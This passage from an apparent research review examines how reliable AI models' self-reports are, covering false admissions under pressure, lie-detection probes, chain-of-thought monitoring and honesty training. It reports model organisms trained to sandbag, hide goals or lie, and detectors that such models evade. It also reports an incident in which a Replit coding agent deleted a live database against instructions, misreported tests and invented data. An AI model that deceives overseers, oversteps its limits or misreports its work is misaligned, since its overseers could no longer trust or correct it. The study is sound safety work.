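If ChatGPT can be led to confess, Kassin asked after the trial, "then who isn't vulnerable?" ChatGPT doesn't suffer from stress, fatigue or lack of sleep, all of which make people more likely to confess falsely.

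The inference works only if ChatGPT has no weaknesses that people lack, and it has several. It had no memory of the period in question to check against Heaton's story and, by Heaton's account, no way to contact OpenAI. Unlike a suspect, who may go to prison, it faced no penalty for confessing. Its training may also have rewarded agreement with the user. The tactics that failed also suggest that its weaknesses differ from ours. Threats and offers of leniency, which work on people through fear and the hope of relief, did not work on ChatGPT. *Research Scientist Gets It Wrong* (Buckley, 2024), a defence of the technique on the Reid firm's own website, counts both among the causes of false confessions in people.

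So we can learn little from Heaton's trial about how vulnerable people are to making false confessions, but we already have evidence from real cases. The Intercept reports that about 29% of people exonerated by DNA testing had falsely confessed. In more than half of the exonerations that involved a false confession, the questioning had lasted over 12 hours. Amanda Knox, who wrote about Heaton's trial, spent nearly four years in an Italian prison after falsely confessing. She says the police questioned her for 53 hours over five days.

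### False admissions without an accuser

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how often models make false admissions. They asked three ordinary models 40 questions about each of four traits that they had trained into their model organisms. Nobody had trained the ordinary models to have these traits, so the researchers counted every admission as false.

| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
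|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing academic citations | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Dodging requests that could increase animal suffering | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Flattering users who seem to be Anthropic researchers | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Promoting itself over other models | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

Each 2.5% represents one answer. Across all 160 questions, Llama made 31 false admissions, Qwen3.6 made four and Qwen3.5 made one. The questions were direct but didn't include threats or invented evidence like Heaton's, so Llama's false admissions didn't depend on those tactics.

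Llama's admissions seem to reflect a general tendency to say yes rather than knowledge of its real faults. It admitted to inventing citations and to protecting animals at the same rate, but if it had been drawing on such knowledge, it should have admitted to inventing citations more often. Those admissions might still deserve more credit than they got, since language models do invent citations.

A smaller set of 11 questions about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, shows the same problem more vividly. Llama 3.3 70B made three false admissions and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B made six. The 8B model said that it sandbagged only on one coding benchmark, only on a kind of security challenge, only on a set of maths problems, and also on every task. It then correctly answered a question about whether it would always try its best. These answers can't all be true, so they are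 hard to see as reports of anything the model believed about itself. Google's Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI got all 11 questions right.

The comparison can't show that Meta trained Llama to agree with people and Alibaba trained Qwen not to. The models differ in developer, age and size, and the Qwen models can write a chain of thought before answering, which Llama 3.3 does not. Cooney and colleagues also compared only finished models, with no versions from before and after preference training. Their results do show that turning a language model into an assistant doesn't inevitably produce false admissions at Llama's rate. Low capability doesn't seem to fully explain that rate either. Gemma 3 27B scores lower than Llama 3.3 on the capability index the researchers used (10 against 14), yet it made no false admissions, though it faced only the 11 questions.

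Qwen's low rates don't prove self-knowledge either, because a model that always says no will never make a false admission. In DeTure's study, Qwen 3.5 models usually denied having preferences or experiences, while Llama models almost never did. The two families may have opposite habits when asked about their inner workings. To check, researchers would need to ask the Qwen models about embarrassing faults they really have.

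### Repetition and argument

Llama made its false admissions readily. Other researchers have measured how models respond to repeated pressure from a user, but they asked about facts and plans rather than the model's own actions.

In a *Scientific Reports* paper, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested seven models on 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", repeating each one 50 times within one conversation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that the models affirmed the false statement in anywhere from 0.08% of responses (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 12.3% (ChatGPT 3.5). ChatGPT 3.5 accepted three of the 100 statements the first time it saw them and 18 by the fiftieth. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim.

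Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations. If models agree more readily when they have less information, then an agent should be especially prone to agreeing with claims about commands it has forgotten, since it may have no information about them at all.

The researchers also tried 33 increasingly forceful prompts, from mild disagreement to insults. Most models resisted these better than plain repetition. Inc. Russia reports that ChatGPT 3.5's rate fell from 12.3% to 2.6%. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 1% to 22.2%, but it often replied with sarcasm, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether it was agreeing. These are old models, and the researchers warn that the versions they tested may be out of date.

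Rodriguez and colleagues then gave each model, in a new conversation, its own responses that had affirmed a false claim. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform*, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors, while ChatGPT 3.5 corrected only 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors.

The correction came in a new conversation without the 50 repetitions, so it fits two explanations equally well. The model may have known better all along and merely complied, or the repetitions may have created a belief that disappeared with them. A study that its researchers describe in The Laconia Daily Sun has the same limitation. Models first wrote true and false statements about a film or book, then checked them in a separate interaction, and sometimes accepted statements they had already marked as false when given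 a suggestive nudge. Both compliance and a temporary change of belief can explain these cases, but simple ignorance can't. Only a test inside the original conversation, like the one with the release notes, could distinguish the two.

Newer models seem to give in to pressure less often. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested about 60 models from 13 vendors on nine scripted scenes, in each of which a user pushes the model for four turns. One user claims to teach maths and insists with growing contempt that 5 × 9 is 54, while others want a fake doctor's note or encouragement for a terrible plan. A model "folds" if it gives up the position that Parikh decided it should keep. Models folded in 22% of conversations on the first three scenes and 34% on the other six. More capable models folded less often, with rank correlations of −0.64 and −0.69 between folding and a public capability index.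 The newer models were nearly always the more capable ones, so Parikh can't tell whether newness or capability explains the difference.

The rates may not be typical. Parikh chose six of the scenes because models disagreed on them, and some "folds" involved no pressure. For example, 94% of the models that wrote the doctor's note did so in their first reply.

A study by UNESCO and University College London found much worse results. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* reports that accuracy on climate questions fell by 31–35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed correct answers. In eight out of ten cases where a model switched to a wrong answer, it did so at the first mild objection. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) says that all 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers. It also points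 out that the study names only two of the models and gives no results for individual models, so we can't tell whether recent models did better, as Parikh's results would suggest. The climate questions may also have been harder than a question about whether cheese is green.

### Apologies that concede nothing, and apologies that concede too much

An apology is easy to mistake for an admission. Parikh cites a study by Alnasser and colleagues that challenged 14 models in 2,310 scenarios and found that models usually stood by their claims when they apologized. A model that writes "I'm sorry, but 5 × 9 is 45" is apologizing without admitting an error. If the accused agent writes "I'm sorry for the confusion", the programmer still doesn't know whether it is admitting to the edit.

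Sometimes the apology contains a doubtful self-report. In one of Parikh's scenes, a nursing student plans to leave in their final semester to run an Etsy shop that made $2,000 last month. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, warned the student twice. When the student asked the model to be happy for them, it apologised for having "kept focusing on the risks". After another complaint, it said it had missed what the student was asking for. All nine OpenAI models from 2026 gave in on this scene in both runs.

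Parikh notes that the model said nothing false and that a reasonable person might have done the same. That seems a fair judgement of the conversation, but the model's reply is less reassuring as a self-report, because the model described its own sound advice as a failing once the user was unhappy.

TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* describes a similar case from an informal test. ChatGPT largely kept to the scientific consensus when a journalist disputed its answers about climate change. After the journalist made emotional appeals and threatened to delete the account, ChatGPT apologised for "defending my previous answers" instead of engaging properly with the journalist's evidence. Some of that evidence was invented, so ChatGPT had been right to defend its answers.

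In both cases the model backed down about its own conduct but not about the facts. If this is common, studies of factual claims will underestimate how often models make false admissions. Two conversations can't show that it is common, but researchers could easily test it. They could apply the same pressure to a statement about the world and a statement about what the model has just done, with evidence for both in its context, and see which one it abandons sooner.

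### False denials beside false admissions

The same model may admit to things it did not do and deny things it did. Cooney and colleagues asked several model organisms that did sandbag their 11 sandbagging questions. One, called tarun, had learned to do badly on a coding benchmark. It denied this, but falsely claimed both that it did badly only on security challenges and that it did badly only on a set of maths problems. In all, it made four false denials and three false admissions.

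Another model organism, willow, had learned to do badly on those maths problems and admitted it. It also admitted to seven things nobody had trained it to do, including attacking humanity. Its three true admissions were almost worthless as evidence because it gave the incriminating answer to 10 of the 11 questions.

Neither model was necessarily lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to report what its training has taught it, in which case these answers were closer to guesses. Denials about recent actions are different because the agent may still have a record of those actions in its context.

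In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but according to his public posts at the time, it deleted his live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. Lemkin also wrote that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and misreported test results. These were false denials, because the agent presented faulty work as sound.

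When Lemkin asked about the database, the agent admitted deleting it and said that it had panicked. The missing data confirmed the deletion, but no log could confirm that the agent had panicked, and this is just the kind of explanation a contrite employee might give.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The agent's false claim had made the damage sound worse than it was. This is hard to explain as an attempt to please Lemkin, because he wanted his data. The agent may have learned to express contrition in such situations, or it may have been wrong about what Replit's rollback feature could do.

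## How unreliable self-reports are detected

Detecting a false self-report requires something to compare it with. Jason Lemkin found out that Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback by trying it, but he had no similar way to check whether the agent had panicked. Researchers have compared self-reports with records of what happened, the model's answers to the same question in another form, its chain of thought, and the activity inside its network. Records are the most conclusive of these, but they cover the fewest kinds of report.

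### Comparing the report with records

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* describes the simplest record check, which uses only counts and fixed lists of phrases, without AI. It can catch an agent that invents a test run, but most false claims seem to be subtler. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 inaccurate or unsupported claims by type. Only 13 misstated whether or when an action happened or what it changed, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done," but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed.

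Yang and colleagues found these claims by looking for cases where a user objected and the agent backed down, so their collection probably contains few of the errors that users overlook. They checked each claim against the records instead of treating the agent's retraction as proof, and set aside the claims they could neither confirm nor refute from the records.

The researchers also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to break a report into claims and look for evidence about each one in the log, guided by their list of common errors. On 2,356 claims that the researchers had labelled, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the same log and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.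 Some of the improvement may come from FaithDetector using the same definitions that the researchers used to label the claims.

Those definitions matter in borderline cases. One agent said that installing some packages had created a file. The file hadn't existed before, the installation had succeeded, and such installations normally create it. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

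Records can also show which kinds of statement deserve more trust. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of coding agents that were building or improving other agents with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program file that differed from every version it had run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion, but with so few reports, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as about 13%. These agents also volunteered their admissions, so the result may not apply to an agent responding to an angry programmer.

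Omissions are harder to use as evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. The agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. These figures were no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a sparse report is a weak warning sign. The further an agent's work departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. Agents may have been filling gaps in their reports from their plans, but the pattern alone doesn't prove it.

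Automatic labels can miss false reports too. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examined what agents said after taking unauthorised actions. An audit rechecked 19 reports that the study had labelled candid and found that 10 were not, including nine that contained lies. Labels of misrepresentation were more accurate, with 13 of 15 confirmed. The auditor was a language model, so these figures may also contain errors.

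### Asking the same question another way

Researchers can check an agent's claims about what it would do in a situation that hasn't happened yet by asking about it in several ways. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Logs can't be used to check these claims because they only record what has already happened.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models in the abstract and tested whether their answers predicted their behaviour. When models were asked directly, their predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04 on average), and they understated how often they behaved harmfully. The correlation rose to 0.22 when models instead had to choose between two situations, perhaps because they no longer had to state a rate that would reflect badly on them.

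Asking about AI assistants in general gave a correlation of 0.16 and removed most of the understatement. The improvement probably didn't come from self-knowledge, because a model can answer that question from what it has read about AI systems. The different wording therefore showed that something was wrong with the direct answers but didn't provide a good substitute for them.

Presenting a model's answer as another model's can help more. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The models occasionally answer questions on these subjects correctly, which suggests that they have learned facts they usually withhold. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) put 90 such questions to two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and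 tried two ways of getting them to assess their answers. In the confession test, they asked the model whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements. In the classification test, they showed it the same answer as if another model had written it.

In the classification test, both Qwen models came close to the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. The confession test worked fairly well for the larger Qwen model but produced more false admissions. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

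The two tests differed in more than whose answers the model judged, so they don't establish that models judge others more honestly than themselves. The classification prompt explained that the researchers were looking for lies and evasions and repeated the original question, while the confession prompt did neither. Both tests would have been harder if the researchers had included ambiguous answers.

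The classification test relies on the model having the relevant facts independently of the conversation. Any copy of Qwen may have information about what happened in 1989, but a fresh copy of the coding agent has no information about whether the programmer's tests ran. Somebody would have to give it the log, which would turn the test into a record check.

Casademunt and colleagues also changed the format of the original questions. They removed the usual chat layout and had the model continue a transcript in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. In another version, they put 16 questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one. Both changes drew out many more correct facts and also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. Filling the conversation with unrelated chat also helped, so the improvement didn't depend entirely on the examples being truthful. None of the methods eliminated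 false answers.

### Reversing or inventing the accusation

An accusing question can be a test if the questioner already knows the truth. Suppose the programmer has the log and asks the coding agent both "You edited the test file, didn't you?" and "You left it alone, didn't you?" The table shows how three imaginary agents would respond.

| What the agent did | What the programmer suggests | Truthful agent | Agreeable agent | Agent that always denies |
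|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the file | It edited the file | Admits | Admits | Denies |
| Edited the file | It left the file alone | Admits | Denies | Denies |
| Left the file alone | It edited the file | Denies | Admits | Denies |
| Left the file alone | It left the file alone | Denies | Denies | Denies |

The truthful agent and the agreeable one give different answers only when the programmer's suggestion is false. The agreeable agent agrees with the suggestion whatever the facts are, so its reports give the programmer no information about the file. Real models will fall somewhere between these types, so researchers would need to repeat each combination many times and compare the admission rates.

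*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with invented accusations. Its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, contains 365 tasks in which an agent either completes some work correctly or takes over correct work from an earlier session. The agent is then told that this work caused a later problem. In one task, an infrastructure manager says that a website's approved security certificate is causing an error. The files show why the certificate is there, but the evidence that would settle the dispute is on the provider's system, which the agent can't see. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

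Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the blame in 3.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41.0% and the small Qwen-3.5-9B in 68.7%. Another language model judged the runs and agreed with human experts on 85% of those the experts audited, so small differences between models may not mean much. Accepting blame for a later failure also differs from admitting to a specific act, because an agent could reasonably be unsure what caused the failure.

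The agents' replies were a poor guide to what they did next. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the correct work in 12.5% of runs, more than three times as often as it accepted the blame. In 11.5% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 cited evidence that the work was right and then damaged it anyway. A tester who read only the replies would have missed these cases.

Agents were also less likely to use the evidence to reject false blame when they had built and checked the work in the same session than when they had inherited it, by about 7 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the blame in 41.0% of runs in Claude Code but 54.9% in Hermes, another program for running agents, so a false-admission rate measured in one product may not apply to the same model in another.

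Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so an agent that rejected all accusations would appear to have perfect judgement. Mao and colleagues say their design could also include justified accusations, which would show whether models that resist false blame can still recognise their real faults.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model may write down what it is hiding. Cooney and colleagues built model organisms to hide a belief about the user's gender, and one of them wrote in its chain of thought that it knew the user was female and should deny this.

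Cooney and colleagues tested how well another model could spot such lies. They asked GPT-5.5 Pro to read conversations and their chains of thought, with any instructions to lie removed. It rated its confidence that the first model had lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a detection.

The researchers first tested open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters on trivia questions. They told each model to be honest in some conversations and to lie in others, giving it various reasons such as pressure or a role to play. They kept only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, so its false answers were probably not mistakes. Half of the instructions to lie also told the model to stick to its story if challenged.

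The judge's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it correctly identified. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The judge scored at least 0.90 on most of the models, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 on Gemma 3 27B. Those two models answer without first writing a chain of thought, so the judge had little evidence to use. Its success on the other models seems to have come mainly from reading their reasoning.

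Reading a model's chain of thought is a fragile way to detect misleading self-reports. The models in Young's and in Hao and colleagues' experiments often didn't mention what had really influenced their answers. Cooney and colleagues didn't tell their models to hide lies from a reader of the chain of thought, and a model that hid them would be harder to catch. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, meaning that a reader can learn less from it about what the model is doing.

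### Looking inside the model

Cooney and colleagues tested three other detectors that don't depend on reading the chain of thought. Two are probes, small classifiers trained to recognise patterns in the numbers a network computes as it runs.

- The Apollo probe learns from pairs of examples in which a model has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. It then looks for the same difference while the model is giving its answer.
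- The Did-You-Lie probe asks, "did you lie in the last message?" and examines the network's activity as the model says yes or no. The probe can disagree with the answer the model gives.
- The Unrelated Questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. It uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", usually recorded as logarithms and called logprobs, to judge whether the model has just lied.

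The researchers trained each detector separately for each model and set its threshold so that about 1% of ordinary chat answers would trigger an alarm. On the trivia questions, all four detectors, including the chain-of-thought judge, tended to do better with more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models).

These models were lying because someone had just told them to. Developers are more worried about models that have learned to lie in training, so Cooney and colleagues also tested the detectors on 13 model organisms. They built seven types on each of two related Qwen models, but left out one of the 14 combinations because it didn't lie consistently enough. Four types had the traits described earlier, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Two had a fixed belief about the user's gender, and one deliberately did badly on maths questions in English.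 The researchers asked each of the 13 models directly about its hidden behaviour and about behaviours it didn't have.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy when told to lie | Balanced accuracy on model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

The figures for the first three detectors are medians. The judge's two figures in the middle column are its scores on trivia lies the two Qwen models told before the researchers turned them into model organisms.

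The Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions detector did little better than guessing on the model organisms. Both also failed when a model was instructed, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so training wasn't the only reason. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 with the instructions, which suggests that training caused its later drop.

The threshold was part of the problem too. Researchers can measure how well a detector ranks answers without choosing a threshold, by counting how often a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. On the model organisms, the Apollo probe scored the lie higher 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Its scores partly separated lies from honest answers, but a threshold based on ordinary chat made poor use of them. To set a better threshold, developers would need known lies from the model they were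 investigating, which they usually don't have.

The results also provide little evidence about false admissions. The model organisms lied by denying their hidden behaviour, so the test measured how well detectors catch false denials. When the researchers trained the Did-You-Lie probe, they discarded cases in which an honest model falsely confessed to lying, so the training data contained no examples of the error an innocent coding agent makes when it apologises for editing a file.

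A lie detector also can't be expected to catch a false statement that the model believes. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two models that behaved in the same hostile way. The "liar" concealed its intentions, while the "fanatic" had a rationalisation for its hostility. Two kinds of probe detected the liar 96–100% of the time and the fanatic only 0–21%. Many false self-reports may be more like the fanatic's case. If preference training produces confabulation, or if an agent has come to accept a programmer's accusation, there may be no hidden contrary belief for a probe to find.

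### The circularity of proving a hidden belief

Researchers can test a lie detector only on lies that another method has already identified, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection.

Cooney and colleagues used a judge that read the chain of thought to detect hidden beliefs in their model organisms. When they built these models, they discarded examples in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. This gave the judge an advantage over the other detectors, because it read the same kind of text. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's score of 0.82 is partly a result of this selection.

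A judge's measured detection rate can be well above its true rate if researchers can test it only on lies they can confirm. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and researchers can confirm only the 60 that its chain of thought reveals. If the judge catches 54 of those, its measured rate is 90%. If it catches none of the other 40, its true rate is 54%, but nobody can calculate that figure because the test leaves those lies out.

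The maths model organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including puzzles that disguised the mathematics in a story, which makes a memorised response less likely. This doesn't prove that the belief was active each time the model denied it, and the evidence again depended on reading the chain of thought. Casademunt and colleagues used models that were already censored, so they didn't have to train them to lie, but they still had to infer what the models knew from occasional correct answers.

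Faulty labels can distort the results in other ways. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check a public dataset of supposed lies, in which models had answered multiple-choice questions under a harmful framing. Its judgments differed from the labels for 34% of the answers marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. They also repeated an earlier test in which the Apollo probe had reportedly caught 96% of lies. They found that the released code set the alarm threshold differently from the published method, and correcting this reduced the figure to 73.2%.

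Researchers have concluded that current detectors can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". Weaker signals could still help investigators decide where to look. When the question is about an agent's action, a programmer can check the agent's statement against a log of what it did, which can show that the statement is false without establishing what the agent believed.

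### What an admission is worth

If real faults are rare, most of a model's admissions can be false even when it admits most of its real faults. Suppose a developer questions an agent after 1,000 runs. The agent broke a rule in 20 of them and truthfully admits 90% of those violations, or 18. It may also falsely admit to violations in some of the other 980 runs. The table uses three possible false-admission rates. The first two are close to those Cooney and colleagues measured for Llama 3.3 and two Qwen models.

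| False-admission rate | Expected false admissions | All admissions | Share of admissions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 196 | 214 | 8.4% |
| 2.5% | 24.5 | 42.5 | 42.4% |
| 1% | 9.8 | 27.8 | 64.7% |

If the agent falsely admits to breaking the rule in 20% of the runs where it followed it, more than nine out of ten of its admissions are false. Even if that rate is 1%, about a third of its admissions are false. If the agent agrees with accusations, and so admits 90% of the time whether or not it broke the rule, only 2% of its admissions are true. Violations also make up 2% of all runs, so the developer has learned nothing by asking.

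Unreliable admissions can still reduce the number of logs a developer has to check. At a false-admission rate of 20%, a developer who checks the logs of only the 214 runs with admissions will find 18 of the 20 violations. But if the developer treated all 214 runs as violations, or trained the agent on them as if they were, 196 of those labels would be wrong.

The developer might ask each question three times and count an admission only if the agent makes it all three times. If the errors were independent, this would reduce the false-admission rate from 20% to 0.8%. The share of real violations counted as admitted would fall to about 73%, but 65% of the counted admissions would be true.

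That improvement disappears if the answers share a bias. Suppose something about the question leads the agent to accept blame for the same 196 innocent runs in every round, while it also admits the same 18 real violations. After three rounds, the developer still has 214 admissions, and 8.4% of them are true. Asking again in the same conversation could make things worse, since some models in Rodriguez and colleagues' study accepted more false statements as users repeated them.

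Rewording a question is more useful than repeating it, because a different wording may not trigger the same error. The model organism that admitted to "a hidden objective" but not "a secret objective" might have answered yes every time it was asked the first question. Its conflicting answers to the two wordings showed that it was unreliable, but not which answer was true.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can fail to reveal much of what it knows. Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten answers to each sensitive question from the smaller Qwen model and recovered 26% of the facts they were looking for. After they trained the model on honesty examples about unrelated topics, ten answers per question recovered 73%, so the original model had already known many of the facts missing from its answers.

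## Whether models can be trained to report honestly

Suppose the coding agent edited a test file, and a grader would give its work 3 points if it knew about the edit and 8 if it didn't. If a single score covers both the work and the closing message, the agent loses 5 points by admitting the edit. Developers could instead score the work first, then ask the agent whether it broke a rule and add 1 point for a true answer. An agent whose work scored 8 would then get 9 points if it admits the edit and 8 if it denies it. An agent that left the file alone gets the extra point by saying so, which is an advantage over a blanket penalty on agreeing with accusations.

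The guilty agent keeps its 8 points for work that broke the rule, much as a person who reports their own wrongdoing might receive immunity. If developers later used the admission to lower the score for the work, the agent would earn 4 points for admitting the edit and 8 for denying it. Developers therefore need another way to discourage the violation.

### Who judges the report

The extra point encourages honesty only if whoever awards it can tell whether the report is true. If the grader can't see the command log, the agent is again rewarded for saying what the grader will believe. If that grader finds a contrite admission more believable than a flat denial, the extra point will teach agents to confess to things they didn't do.

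A lie detector could replace the grader. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training a model with one can make it more honest or better at evading the detector. In one example the researchers examined closely, the detector mostly tracked whether an answer was true, but they could still fool it with an answer they wrote themselves. A model tries far more answers during training than a person would, and training reinforces any that get past the detector.

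Most studies train models on reports whose truth the researchers already know, in the hope that honesty will carry over to questions nobody can check.

### Training on planted mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, call their version self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers falsely. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the false answers, so it learned to make mistakes as well as admit them. They had planted the mistakes themselves, so they didn't need a grader to judge the replies.

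The test was very different from the training. The model worked through four long tasks, such as making bookings or tutoring a user. In half the runs, its prompt included a second objective that the user wouldn't want and an instruction to keep it secret. The researchers then asked the model to choose between two statements, that it had a secret objective or that it did not.

They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of hidden aims the model admitted) with precision (the share of its admissions that were true):

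**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Ordinary GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it never admitted to a hidden objective. After the training it scored 0.98, and it made false admissions only 0–1% of the time. A model that admitted to a hidden objective in every run would have scored 0.67, so a habit of confessing can't explain the result.

The trained model also revealed what the aims were. Li and colleagues divided each aim into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten rounds of questioning. They recovered 28–100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from ordinary GPT-4.1. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference in three of the four tasks.

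The training data is balanced so that in half the examples the right reply is to stand by the answer, which guards against false admissions. The wording may also have helped. The user asked whether the answer was true, so the model admitted a mistake by saying "no" and never learned to say "yes" to an accusation. Li and colleagues didn't try an unbalanced set, so nobody knows how much the balance contributed. They found that reversing 10% of the replies about truth weakened the effect.

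The test for false admissions was also fairly easy. The innocent model could see that its prompt contained no secret aim, and the question included denial as an option. An agent that can no longer see its early commands has less evidence of what it did, and an angry programmer puts more pressure on it to agree.

### Admitting an aim while still pursuing it

The training had no significant effect on what the model did before the questioning, so it would not have helped a developer who didn't ask. The model completed the hidden aims about as often as it did before the training (45–100% of the time, depending on the task) and was about as good at avoiding a monitor's suspicion.

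The hidden aims came from the prompt, so the model could read them while it answered. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the model will disclose its aims, but a poor test of self-knowledge. Confessing also meant disobeying an instruction. In a separate test, the trained model followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this decline contributed to the confessions but doubt it was the main cause. Settling the question would require a test in which confessing breaks no instruction.

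The choice of question also mattered. When the researchers asked whether the model's responses were harmful, the F1 score was only 0.32 for one wording and 0.55 for another. Some of the aims weren't obviously harmful, which partly explains the low scores. The researchers also suspect that the model was still reluctant to call itself "harmful" or "unsafe" because of its earlier RLHF training.

Other versions of the training suggest that the method teaches a model to report what it believes. When the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, with the false answers supplied for it, the honesty largely failed to carry over to the hidden aims. In another version, they used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Most of the effect disappeared when they trained it to call its wrong answers false, but much of it came back when they trained it to call them true, as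 it apparently believed. The method should therefore help with lies, but an agent that wrongly believes it ran the tests would still say it had.

The method has a drawback for a working assistant, since the trained model gave false answers to 39% of new school-level questions. Developers could leave the assistant unchanged and train a separate copy for questioning. When Li and colleagues gave such a copy the transcripts of ordinary GPT-4.1's work, it scored 0.90 on the main question but no longer reliably withstood the cover stories.

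### Anthropic's comparison of honesty techniques

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of methods at Anthropic. They used five settings in which Claude models give dishonest answers. In two, the prompt put pressure on the publicly available Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the other three, researchers had trained a model to conceal something, such as a coded instruction or a hidden goal. None of the methods could use examples from these settings.

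The best training data showed a model admitting that it had been given deceptive instructions or had lied earlier. Fine-tuning on this kind of data raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, averaged over the five settings. Adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

The gains in lie detection were smaller. Wang and colleagues asked each model, in a separate context, to judge whether its own statements were false, and measured how often it rated a lie as more likely to be false than an honest statement. The models were already fairly good at this before any honesty training, averaging 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best method raised the average to 0.88.

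The methods did worst on the model with a hidden goal, which earlier researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. It scored 36% after fine-tuning on honesty data and 10% with prompting alone. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how much information this model has about its own goal, so they can't say what the highest possible score is.

That score measured how often the model revealed its tendency to seek reward, so a general habit of confessing would have raised it too. One of the printed confessions lists real trained habits, such as recommending chocolate in recipes, but also "an instruction to maintain an air of mystery about my inner workings", which doesn't appear in the prompt. This may be a garbled account of how the model was trained to hide its goal, or the model may have made it up.

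Some of the gain from honesty training may have little to do with honesty. Casademunt and colleagues trained censored Qwen models on similar data and found that ordinary chat data also made their answers more truthful, perhaps by undoing some of the censorship training, though honesty data worked better. Wang and colleagues likewise found that training on honesty data worked clearly better than training on unrelated code, instructions or web text. Casademunt and colleagues warn that training on confessions might make a model confess more after honest answers as well as dishonest ones.

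Wang and colleagues didn't test whether an honest version of a model could supply the reward for training another version, and they are unsure whether this would be practical. Their results show that training can make reports more honest, but not that the reports would stay honest once a model's reward depended on them.

### Reports about learned habits

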